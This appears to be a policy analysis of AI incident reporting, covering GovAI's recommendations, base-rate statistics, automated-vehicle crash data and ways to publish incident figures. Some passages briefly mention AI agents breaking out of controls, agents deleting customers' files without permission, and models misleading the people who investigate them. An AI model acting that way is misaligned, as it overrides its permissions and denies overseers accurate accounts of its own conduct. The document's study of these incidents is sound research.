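GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for the state and EU laws:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours.
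7. Require companies to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first would probably make the most difference to the three cases. State forms already include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the laws cover more than products on sale. The breaches fell outside the laws mainly because they did not cause enough harm. The fourth would help organisations such as Medicare, which may otherwise depend on the developer to tell them whose agent got in.

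Critics of broad reporting duties worry about the volume of reports. In *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might "not produce information that's all that useful". Thierer preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits.

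Experience with other schemes gives some support to the worry about too many reports. The FDA began accepting the unpublished spreadsheets because it had too many similar device reports to read. Including near misses in AI reporting could add many more. Unless the rules define a near miss carefully, an agent that tries a blocked action thousands of times could generate more reports than a regulator could read.

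However, Thierer spoke in December 2025, before the breaches of 2026. The states adopted roughly the narrow focus he recommended, and their definition has not clearly covered any of the breakouts since. If the duty to report produces no reports, companies can comply easily, but regulators learn nothing from it.

Caroline Jeanmarie, director of US AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, proposed a compromise. Reports would be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This would limit paperwork, but reporting the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would probably have been voluntary. Regulators could instead require full reports on serious near misses and a simple quarterly count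 of minor ones. They could publish the counts from the start, which the FDA did not do.

The objection about lawsuits is harder to answer. A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could help someone suing the company. Jeanmarie argues that reporting reduces this risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on the lessons can show that it behaved reasonably. This argument works only if the company fixed the problem, because a report of a fault it then left alone would be evidence against it.

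GovAI's seventh recommendation could make that worse. A mandatory plan to fix an AI system would create the same kind of record as the written security recommendations that data breach lawyers already discourage. The seventh recommendation's success would therefore depend heavily on the safe harbour in the sixth, which would need to protect developers from use of the report in court as well as from fines. Otherwise, developers would still have good reason to write as little as possible.

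Matias and Zhang also think New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose making reports less burdensome to file. They add that nobody has agreed on standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and that some models have an incentive to mislead the people who test or investigate them. An investigator who relied on an agent's own account of a breach could therefore reach the wrong conclusion, which is a good reason to preserve specified data, as GovAI proposes.

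McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, argues that AI companies have a commercial interest in official figures. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without them, the public will blame even the most responsible AI company for harm done by the least responsible one. McGregor thinks customers trust aviation far more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. The AI laws do not yet collect anything comparable to miles flown. GovAI's summary doesn't mention usage figures either, though its proposal to specify which data developers must preserve could include them.

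## How to calculate a base rate from incident reports

A base rate follows from the number of reports, the reporting fraction and the exposure:

base rate = reports ÷ (reporting fraction × exposure)

Most reporting schemes, like the FDA's device database MAUDE, supply only the number of reports. A regulator with even rough estimates of the other two numbers can still publish a useful range.

### A worked example

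Suppose a developer's AI agents carry out 1.2 billion office tasks in a year, and a regulator receives 24 confidential reports of those agents deleting customers' files without permission. The reported rate is 24 ÷ 1.2 billion, or 20 per billion tasks.

Chance makes this figure uncertain. Even if the agents stayed equally reliable, the next year might bring 19 reports or 31. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. For a count of 24, it gives a 95% interval of about 15.4 to 35.7 reports, or 13 to 30 per billion tasks. The interval is too narrow if the events are not independent, for example if one faulty update caused ten of the deletions.

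The Poisson interval also doesn't account for unreported incidents. The table shows how the estimate changes if the reporting fraction is below 1.

| Reporting fraction | Estimated incidents per billion tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13 to 30 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 21 to 50 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 32 to 74 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 64 to 149 |

If the regulator knows only that the fraction lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the estimate of the true rate could be from 33 to 100. More reports would not narrow that range. With 240 reports over 12 billion tasks, the interval for the reported rate would shrink to about 18 to 23, but the estimate of the true rate would still range from 33 to 100.

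A regulator that doesn't know the reporting fraction can still follow the trend, as long as the fraction stays constant. If reports per billion tasks fall by half, so does the true rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, prefer trends to absolute figures for this reason. The fraction is least likely to stay constant in the first years of a reporting duty, such as Switzerland's.

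### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

A second list of incidents can help estimate the reporting fraction. Suppose news stories, lawsuits and customers' posts have made 15 of the deletions public, and nine of them are also among the 24 confidential reports. Together, the two lists contain 30 different incidents. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates how many more are on neither list.

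Nine of the 15 public cases, or 60%, reached the regulator. If the public cases are typical, the regulator heard about 60% of all incidents, so its 24 reports stand for 40. Chapman's estimator is a version of this calculation that corrects for a bias in small samples:

(24 + 1) × (15 + 1) ÷ (9 + 1) − 1 = 39

That would mean 32.5 incidents per billion tasks and a reporting fraction of about 0.62. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of roughly 30 to 50 incidents. The total can't be below 30, because the lists already contain that many.

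The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Severe incidents usually violate this assumption. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, the developer will find it hard not to report it, and a journalist will probably hear of it too. If the agent deletes one old spreadsheet, the developer may not report it and journalists may not hear of it. The table shows an invented set of incidents that would produce the same two lists.

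| | All incidents | Reported to the regulator | Public | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Minor | 60 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 75 | 24 | 15 | 9 |

Here the true number is 75, almost twice the estimate of 39. Most of the public cases are severe, and the regulator heard about most severe cases, so its reporting fraction appears to be 0.6 instead of the true 0.32. Applying Chapman's estimator separately to severe and minor cases raises the estimate to 53. That is still too low, and the estimate for minor cases depends heavily on the single minor case that appears on both lists.

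Poor matching causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If the confidential reports are so vague that the regulator recognises only six of the nine shared cases, the estimate rises from 39 to 56. The two lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. If the matching is good, a regulator should generally treat the result as a minimum, since severe cases are likely to reach both lists.

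Other methods don't need a second list. Bisogni and colleagues compared states with different laws to estimate how many data breaches stayed hidden, and US health inspectors checked hospital records for harm that staff had not reported. An auditor could check an AI developer's logs in the same way. At 50 incidents per billion tasks, an auditor reading a random sample would have to read about 20 million tasks to expect to find one incident. It would be much faster to search the logs for deletions and check those, or to start from customer complaints.

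### What zero reports can show

If the regulator had received no reports, the best estimate of the reported rate would be zero, but the true rate could still be higher. If the expected number of reports were three, there would be a 5% chance of receiving none, so the 95% upper limit on the reported rate is three divided by the exposure. For 1.2 billion tasks, that is 2.5 reports per billion tasks. With a reporting fraction of 0.2, the upper limit on the incident rate is 12.5 per billion tasks.

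Zero reports from a little-used product are much weaker evidence of a low incident rate. If the agents had carried out only one million tasks, the same rule would give an upper limit of 3,000 reports per billion tasks. And if companies may be ignoring the duty to report altogether, zero reports put no limit on the rate. The regulator therefore needs to publish the exposure alongside the zero, with some evidence that companies do report incidents. Readers could learn little from a zero in the first state summaries of AI incidents, because the legal definitions exclude most failures.

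### The US order on automated-driving crashes

Cars provide the best real example of a base rate for an AI system. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires certain companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, are meant to do all the driving under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible.

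For both kinds of system, companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, they must also report crashes that led to a tow or to a certain amount of property damage. Reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days, and the rest are due monthly.

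NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable files, with the name of the company, the model of car, the month, the circumstances and a written account. It removes personal details. A company can also ask it to keep three fields confidential:

- the version of the automation software
- whether the car was operating under the conditions its system was designed for
- the written account of the crash

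Few mandatory schemes publish as much as NHTSA's crash reporting scheme. However, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA does not calculate crash rates. It warns that a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

The reporting fraction also varies between companies. Robotaxis have many sensors and send data to their operators, so the operator usually learns of a crash quickly. Manufacturers of privately owned cars may not find out unless the owner tells them. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may therefore report more crashes than one whose cars do not. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford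 had been collecting data from its cars, but the data was not designed to reveal crashes. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to have a duty to identify and report incidents if they are technically able to monitor their vehicles.

Some reports arrive late. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

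Changes to the order make it hard to compare years, because they lower the number of reported crashes without making cars safer. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report minor automated-driving crashes below a property damage threshold. They also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car needed a tow, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

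The number of filings also differs from the number of crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings on automated driving and removed older versions of the same report, duplicates, crashes in parking lots and cases where the system was not driving. This left 2,450 crashes.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage, which the order does not require. It also publishes the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its figures against NHTSA's files. The latest peer-reviewed paper behind its figures, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

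| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the reporting fraction is 0.68. Waymo uses this fraction to adjust the human injury-crash rate upward. The adjusted rate is 3.77 per million miles, which implies a police-reported rate of about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

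Waymo did not correct the other human rates. It knows of no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, so its advantage in that category may be larger than the table shows. The 32% is a national estimate, so the share could differ in Waymo's cities.

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rates for where its cars drive, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The rates don't account for time of day, because the public data on human mileage are yearly averages.

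Another mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles in crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 could make a robotaxi that is as safe as the average car seem almost twice as dangerous.

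Waymo's serious-injury rate is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 57 or 58 over the same distance. The Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the difference. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so the zero there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. In Atlanta they would have had about two, so Waymo would have had roughly a 15% chance of having none even if its cars were no safer.

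The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached similar results with a different method in Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*. Waymo had raised the human count to include unreported crashes. IIHS instead excluded Waymo's minor crashes, counting only those that a person would normally report to the police. It found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

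In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate of about four crashes per million miles, that distance would produce roughly two crashes, so one more or one fewer would have changed Waymo's rate by roughly half.

Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Jang found that 52% of crashed driverless vehicles had no passenger, so nobody inside could be hurt. In a comparison of fairly severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, the lack of passengers accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often someone was injured. Empty cars can't explain the gap in IIHS's overall crash rate, because that rate includes crashes without injuries.

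*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that accounting for exposure is better than using a raw count but does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the result also depends on the roads, the conditions and the choice of benchmark. Waymo's figures are convincing largely because outsiders can check those choices.

### When a company withholds mileage or narratives

A crash count can't be converted into a crash rate without the number of miles driven. Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The service began with about a dozen cars, with human safety monitors on board, and slowly grew. The rate would be 28 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven 500,000 miles, but only seven if they had driven two million. The federal files don't include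 the mileage, and IIHS could make its comparison only for Waymo because no other company had published enough data.

Fleet size is a rough substitute for mileage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (October 2026) estimated that there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. But a parked car counts the same as one that drives all day. The estimate also came eight months after the count of 14 crashes, and the fleet had probably changed a lot by then.

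Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that, for most of a year, Tesla was also the only automated-driving operator with every crash narrative redacted. In May 2026, Tesla made all 17 narratives public. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, although some were worrying. The redactions had therefore hidden information that was partly favorable to Tesla.

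Later robotaxi narratives have also been public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about a crash in Dallas that is listed in the data as a collision with a fixed object. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care. A researcher who saw only the category might have assumed that the car hit something like a wall.

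Tesla still redacts some reports about driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with the system engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted. Consumer Reports argues that companies may have real trade secrets to protect, but the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

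Researchers can learn something without mileage by comparing types of crash. Jang used a language model to sort the federal narratives into the categories that US crash statistics use for human drivers, then compared driverless crashes with human ones for 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the figure was 0.23 to 0.46 times. The second finding is less certain because researchers can't directly check from the federal data how well the model recognised those crashes.

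Jang also used the number of times a car was hit from behind as a stand-in for exposure, since a car that spends more time in traffic will be hit more often, whoever is driving it. Human-driven cars rear-end other vehicles about as often as they are rear-ended. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended (a ratio of about 0.12). This ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and caused others to hit them, though Jang saw no sign of that in the data.

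None of this gives a crash rate, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo but ten times as many per mile.

The narratives also leave out important facts. In 46% of the crashes where the federal data named a police agency, the narrative did not mention the police and the model classified the crash as one that a person would not normally have reported. A regulator that wants to count such facts should ask about each one in a separate field.

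### Why news-based databases don't give rates

For most other AI systems, the largest public collections of incidents come from the news. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The OECD's incident count is more than six times as high mainly because the two databases work differently.

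People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which ones describe the same event. The OECD monitor collects articles automatically and uses language models to sort them. It processes news in four-day windows, so a report of a lawsuit or another follow-up story published weeks later can appear as a new incident. The AI Incident Database counts an alleged harm or near harm as an incident, while the OECD requires actual harm and puts possible harms in a separate category.

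Much of what enters the AI Incident Database depends on press coverage. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found between one and 58 media reports for each incident and warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. The database will probably include a chatbot that insults an American celebrity but omit a credit-scoring model that slightly disadvantages thousands of people in a country with little English-language press.

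A few volunteers can also change the count. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's entries by May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. If one of them stopped submitting for a while, the count might fall even if there were just as many incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two to 12. Two of the 2025 entries described large numbers of people or chatbots, so the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000.

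Dividing these counts by exposure gives a usable rate only if both cover the same places and period. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divided incidents involving automated vehicles in the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million automated miles driven in California, and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But some of the incidents happened outside California, and some were near misses or software faults. The paper advises caution in comparing the figure with human crash rates.

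News databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody expected. They also give a minimum count of harms, since the true total can't be lower than the number of genuine cases on record.

### Measuring the use of general-purpose AI

Miles work well for cars because most crashes happen while a car is moving, and one mile is roughly similar to another. General-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent. The table compares four possible measures, including tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

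| Measure | Works best for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up over time, such as emotional dependence | One person may use a system once a month and another all day |
| Tasks | Mistakes in a definite job, such as filing a form | A task can take a minute or a week |
| Agent-hours | Failures that become more likely the longer an agent runs unsupervised | A faster model does more in an hour |
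| Tokens | Comparing periods for the same model | Models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work |

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. In the example of the deleted files, suppose the average task took 15 minutes, so that 1.2 billion tasks took 300 million agent-hours. The 24 reports then give a rate of 80 per billion agent-hours. The next year, the agents do the same number of tasks, but the average task takes an hour and reports rise to 72. The rate per task has tripled, from 20 to 60 per billion, but the rate per agent-hour has fallen by a quarter, from 80 to 60 per billion. A customer deciding whether to hand over a job would care more about the rate per task, while an engineer trying to find out whether the agents had become more careful might prefer the rate per agent-hour.

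Tokens are probably the easiest unit to count, because many developers already charge customers by the token. But incidents per token is also the rate that readers can most easily misread. If a new model writes three times as much hidden reasoning before each action, its incidents per token could fall by two-thirds even if it behaves no better.

An incident caused by a group of agents, like a crash involving two cars, can be counted once or once for each participant. If 100 agents work on one project for an hour and together delete a database, a regulator that counts one incident should count one project as the exposure, while a regulator that counts 100 incidents should count 100 agent-hours.

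Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which suggests a narrower measure than any in the table. For deleted files, it would be the number of tasks in which an agent had permission to delete anything, and for dosing errors, the number of prescriptions. These figures are more informative than total use, because a developer could halve a rate based on total use by adding a billion harmless tasks, such as drafting emails. But they are harder to collect, and nobody can collect them for models that people download and run on their own computers.

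To keep the definition clear, Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a given group with a given exposure? They tested this on US conversations in which people sought a chatbot's support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event was a response that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

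The estimate relies mainly on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models gave undesirable responses in a set of difficult test conversations. From those results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the share of undesirable responses was roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to all the main chatbots, using estimates of how many Americans used them.

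| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Undesirable responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 |

On these figures, the number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds while the rate nearly halved. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both the harm rate and the overall risk were getting worse. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

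The direction of the trend is more believable than the rates themselves. OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen to be challenging, so the share of undesirable responses in ordinary use was probably lower. The calculation also applies the 0.15% figure, which comes from late 2025, to both years, so all the growth in exposure comes from growth in the number of users. Most of the conversations with undesirable responses may have led to no physical harm.

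Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so any difference would affect the later figures more. Google had not released comparable data on Gemini users by May 2026.

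## Ways to publish incident data without exposing reporters

A law could make AI developers hand over the usage figures that some of them now withhold. But so few companies train frontier models that if a regulator published an anonymous total, each could work out a rival's numbers. Statistical agencies have long had methods for handling this problem in industries with a few large firms. Those methods work poorly when only two or three companies report, so a regulator also has to decide which facts about a company need protection.

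### What one developer can learn from a total

If only two developers, A and B, report incidents in a given year and the regulator publishes the total without names, each can subtract its own count to find the other's. For example, if the total is 11 and A filed seven reports, A knows that B filed four. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls someone who does this an internal attacker. Customers and journalists can't do the subtraction, but A's sales staff could tell them B's number.

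If total exposure is published too, each of the two developers can also work out the other's reported incident rate. Suppose their agents carried out 1.8 billion tasks in total, of which A's agents did 1.4 billion. A can work out that B's agents did the other 400 million, so B's four reported incidents amount to 10 per billion tasks, twice A's rate of five.

Disclosure control means using statistical methods to publish figures without revealing any one respondent's data. The table shows five such methods applied to the total of 11. The rules for minimum cell sizes, dominance and rounding come from the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for UK government statisticians.

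| Method | What the regulator publishes | What A learns about B | Cost to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | B filed 4 | None |
| Minimum of five companies | Nothing | Nothing | They lose the figure |
| Dominance rule | Nothing | Nothing | They lose the figure |
| Rounding to a multiple of 5 | 10 | B filed between 0 and 7 | The true total could be 6 to 14 |
| Random noise of up to 3 either way | 12, for example | B filed between 2 and 8 | The true total could be 9 to 15 |
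| Delay of one year | 11, a year late | B filed 4, a year late | They have no current figure |

A minimum cell size lets an agency publish a figure only if enough companies contributed to it. The minimum has to count companies, because eleven incidents from only two companies would pass a minimum of five incidents. Combining incident types or several years of data wouldn't help, because the same two companies would still be behind every figure.

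Dominance rules block publication of totals that come mostly from one or two large contributors. One version applies when the largest contributor accounts for more than 60% of the total, so it would block this one, where A's seven reports are 64%. A related test, the p% rule, subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and requires the remainder to be at least a set percentage of the largest contribution, often between 5% and 25%. A total from only two companies always fails this test because the remainder is zero.

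Three more developers could make the total safe to publish. If they filed two, one and no reports, the total would be 14 and the remainder would be three, which is 43% of A's seven reports, so B could no longer estimate A's count closely. But if all three filed zero, the remainder would again be zero and the total would fail the p% rule, even though five companies had contributed.

Rounding keeps more of the information. The UK guidance's preferred method for tables of counts is controlled rounding, which moves each number up or down to a multiple of five while keeping the table's totals consistent. The published figure normally differs from the true one by no more than four. For a count of 11, that difference is smaller than the uncertainty from chance alone, which gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 to 19.7. Rounding does more damage to small numbers. A published zero could mean four incidents,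 so readers couldn't tell whether a company had any incidents that year.

Random noise loses a similar amount of accuracy in a single year, but the errors partly cancel out over time. With the noise in the table, the typical error is about 18% of one year's total and about 6% of a ten-year total. But A can also add up ten years of figures to better estimate B's average. Under differential privacy, a formal standard for adding noise, the amount of noise depends on what the regulator wants to hide. At a common setting, hiding whether any single incident happened shifts the total by about one on average. Hiding a company's entire count, if that could be anything from zero to ten, shifts it by about ten, which would make a total of 11 useless.

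Delaying publication does not make the figures less accurate, and B may have replaced the model by the time A learns B's count. But customers may also have switched to the new model, and they would have no figures for it.

If the regulator breaks the total down by type of incident and hides one of the numbers, readers can recover it by subtracting the others from the total, so the regulator has to hide more numbers. According to the Government Analysis Function, protecting one number can mean hiding up to three others. The yearly summaries that California requires, which must be anonymised and aggregated, could therefore contain very little detail.

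One better option is consent. UK statisticians can publish a company's figures if it agrees in writing, and a developer with a good record might well agree. Another is for lawmakers to extend the reporting duty to companies that use AI agents, such as banks and pharmacy chains. With hundreds of companies reporting, the regulator could publish detailed tables that reveal little about any one of them. For developers, lawmakers still have to choose between a vague total and a precise one that rivals can use to work out each other's figures.

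### Two US systems for the same injuries

Employers in the United States record workplace injuries on standard forms from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses those records for a confidential survey, while OSHA publishes many of them with the employer's name.

| | BLS survey | OSHA's published records |
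|---|---|---|
| Workplaces covered | A sample of about 230,000, chosen to represent nearly all industries | Those that meet criteria for size and industry |
| Checks | BLS contacts employers about figures that look wrong | OSHA publishes most entries with little review |
| What is public | Totals and rates by industry, state, occupation and type of injury | Each workplace's name, address, hours worked and injury totals, plus individual cases from some workplaces |
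| Use in enforcement | None | OSHA can contact workplaces with particular hazards |

The BLS survey yields rates. BLS's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) put the number of cases in private industry at 2.4 million for 2025, or 2.3 per 100 full-time workers. The formula is

rate = cases ÷ hours worked × 200,000

because 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year. Health care and social assistance had 535,500 cases, about twice as many as transportation and warehousing, with 261,000. But the rate was 3.2 in health care and 4.4 in transportation and warehousing, so a worker in a warehouse or lorry was more likely to get hurt. The count alone would have pointed to the wrong industry.

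A federal law on confidential statistics prevents BLS from publishing data that identify an employer without the employer's consent. BLS can't give the data to OSHA either. According to BLS's *osha ita information*, employers can have BLS import the totals they have already sent to OSHA, but BLS doesn't send data to OSHA or tell it which workplaces are in the survey.

The survey is still incomplete despite this secrecy. BLS compared its data with workers' compensation records in several states and found signs that injuries were missing, although it has struggled to measure how many. Interviews suggested that some employers had misunderstood the rules on what to record.

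OSHA's records help the public hold individual workplaces accountable. A job applicant can look up a warehouse and see that it had, for example, 12 injuries over 400,000 hours of work. That comes to six per 100 full-time workers, well above the BLS rate of 4.4 for transportation and warehousing. The two systems work best together because a named workplace's figure means more when readers can compare it with a reliable average.

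OSHA's data can't provide that average. OSHA's *2024 Work Related Injury and Illness Summary* covers 392,735 workplaces and almost 1.5 million cases, but many small workplaces and low-hazard industries don't have to file, and OSHA doesn't adjust for their absence or verify employers' counts. *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation of U.S. Company* examined the data for 2016 to 2022 and raised concerns about entry errors.

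The individual records also show where and how incidents happen. OSHA searched the written accounts for 2024 and found 550 incidents involving robots in manufacturing. Half were in the car and car parts industries, and many of the sudden injuries happened while workers were cleaning or maintaining a robot. A safety manager can act on that without knowing the incident rate. Nobody could calculate the rate from these records because the forms don't ask how many hours people worked near robots.

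Publishing names did not stop employers from filing. By the end of May 2024, 385,448 workplaces had submitted their figures for the previous year, and slightly more had done so by the same point in 2025. These filing counts don't show that employers recorded every injury, and OSHA says some do not.

For AI, the BLS approach would suit the many companies that use agents in their business. A regulator could survey a sample of them in confidence and publish rates by industry. There are too few frontier developers to sample, or for an average to conceal each one's figures, so something closer to OSHA's yearly summaries, which name each company, is more realistic for them.

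### Releasing different details to different people

A regulator can release different parts of an incident report to different audiences at different times. Suppose a developer finds that its agent deletes customers' files whenever a backup program stops responding. The table shows who could get which details, and when.

| Who gets the information | When | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Customers at risk | Immediately | The product's name and how to switch off the faulty feature |
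| Other developers | Within days | What triggers the fault and how to test for it |
| Approved researchers | Once officials have checked the records | Individual cases, in a secure facility |
| The public | On a fixed date each year | The number of incidents and the exposure |
| The public | After an investigation | A named report on the cause and the fix |

An urgent warning has to name the product, but it doesn't need to explain who made the mistake or include the developer's internal emails.

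Some sharing among companies already happens. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that the forum's members signed in March 2025. The forum is an industry body, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards
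- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Companies may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing their own models or improving their defences. The forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. The deletion fault might count as a weakness, although the forum's examples all involve attacks.

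The forum wants to keep this sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. The first point is reasonable. Keeping near-miss reports voluntary would suit the forum's members, who would otherwise have to file them, but it would leave the public with no figures on near misses. A law could protect the messages that companies send one another while still requiring them to report any event that meets the legal definition. The developer would then have to report the deletions whether or not it warned its rivals about the fault, so the warning would create no new duty.

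Researchers need more detail than the public, and BLS lets them analyse individual survey records at its headquarters or at secure federal research centres. They have to submit a research plan, agree to keep the data confidential and use them only for statistics. With similar access to AI incident reports, a researcher could check whether the same software update caused several deletions. Officials would need to review the results before publication, because a chart based on two developers could reveal as much about them as a table.

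Naming a company only after an investigation reduces the risk of blaming it for someone else's mistake. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency to find the causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because they gain access to information about the accident. But an investigation can take a long time, so the yearly figures should be published without waiting for it to finish.

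### Who should receive the reports

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Regulators usually run the mandatory schemes, because they can punish companies that don't comply. Agencies without that power tend to run schemes meant for learning, since people are more willing to confide in them. These agencies also have less reason to avoid collecting bad news, whereas a regulator may worry that many reported incidents will make it look ineffective. Few schemes do well at both enforcement and learning.

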